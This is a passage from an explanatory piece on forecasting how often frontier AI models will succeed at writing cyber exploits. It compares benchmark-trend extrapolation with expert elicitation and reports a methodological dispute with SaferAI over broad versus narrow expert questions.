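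The method also needs a series of similar models, so it fails when a developer adds a new class of model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

A forecast for a year ahead has to cover several releases, possibly including a new class of model. A broad index or a time horizon is the better basis for this because it draws on more models and a longer period. The forecaster then converts the result into exploit success using the most recent exploit scores. The conversion is uncertain, and so is the trend, since Cybench scores reached 82% about six months early and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead on Cyber-ECI.

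If the odds of exploit success double every three months, as they did on ExploitGym after GPT-5.5, an error of seven months changes them fivefold. With a forecast of 50%, the actual success rate could then be anywhere from 17% to 83%. Most past forecasts were too low, which is a reason to take the upper part of that range seriously. But adding seven months to every forecast would be a mistake, because a trend refitted to the newest models already includes their lead over the earlier trend.

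For a rare target that no model has exploited, neither approach has a success rate to start from, and the choice of formula for rare successes can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Expert judgement is then hard to avoid. Experts are better at identifying the steps that still stop a model than at predicting dates, since those who answered 2031 were reasoning about models that could barely write exploits.

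Researchers disagree on whether to ask experts for one overall estimate or several narrower ones. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic argues for giving experts a full description of the model and asking directly about the final outcome, because multiplying many small estimates can leave out something decisive, such as defenders spending more as their losses grow. SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier and that a broad question leads each expert to imagine a different scenario.

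The critic has a good point about benchmarks when the exploit is rare. An expert could learn very little about Mythos Preview's chances against a hardened operating system from its Cybench score, and much more from a record of where its attempts failed. But separate estimates for each step are easier to check, because testers can measure some of the steps, as ExploitBench does for V8. SaferAI would like to ask experts both broad and narrow questions and use the broad answers to correct the narrow ones, but it has not yet had the time or money to consult enough of them.
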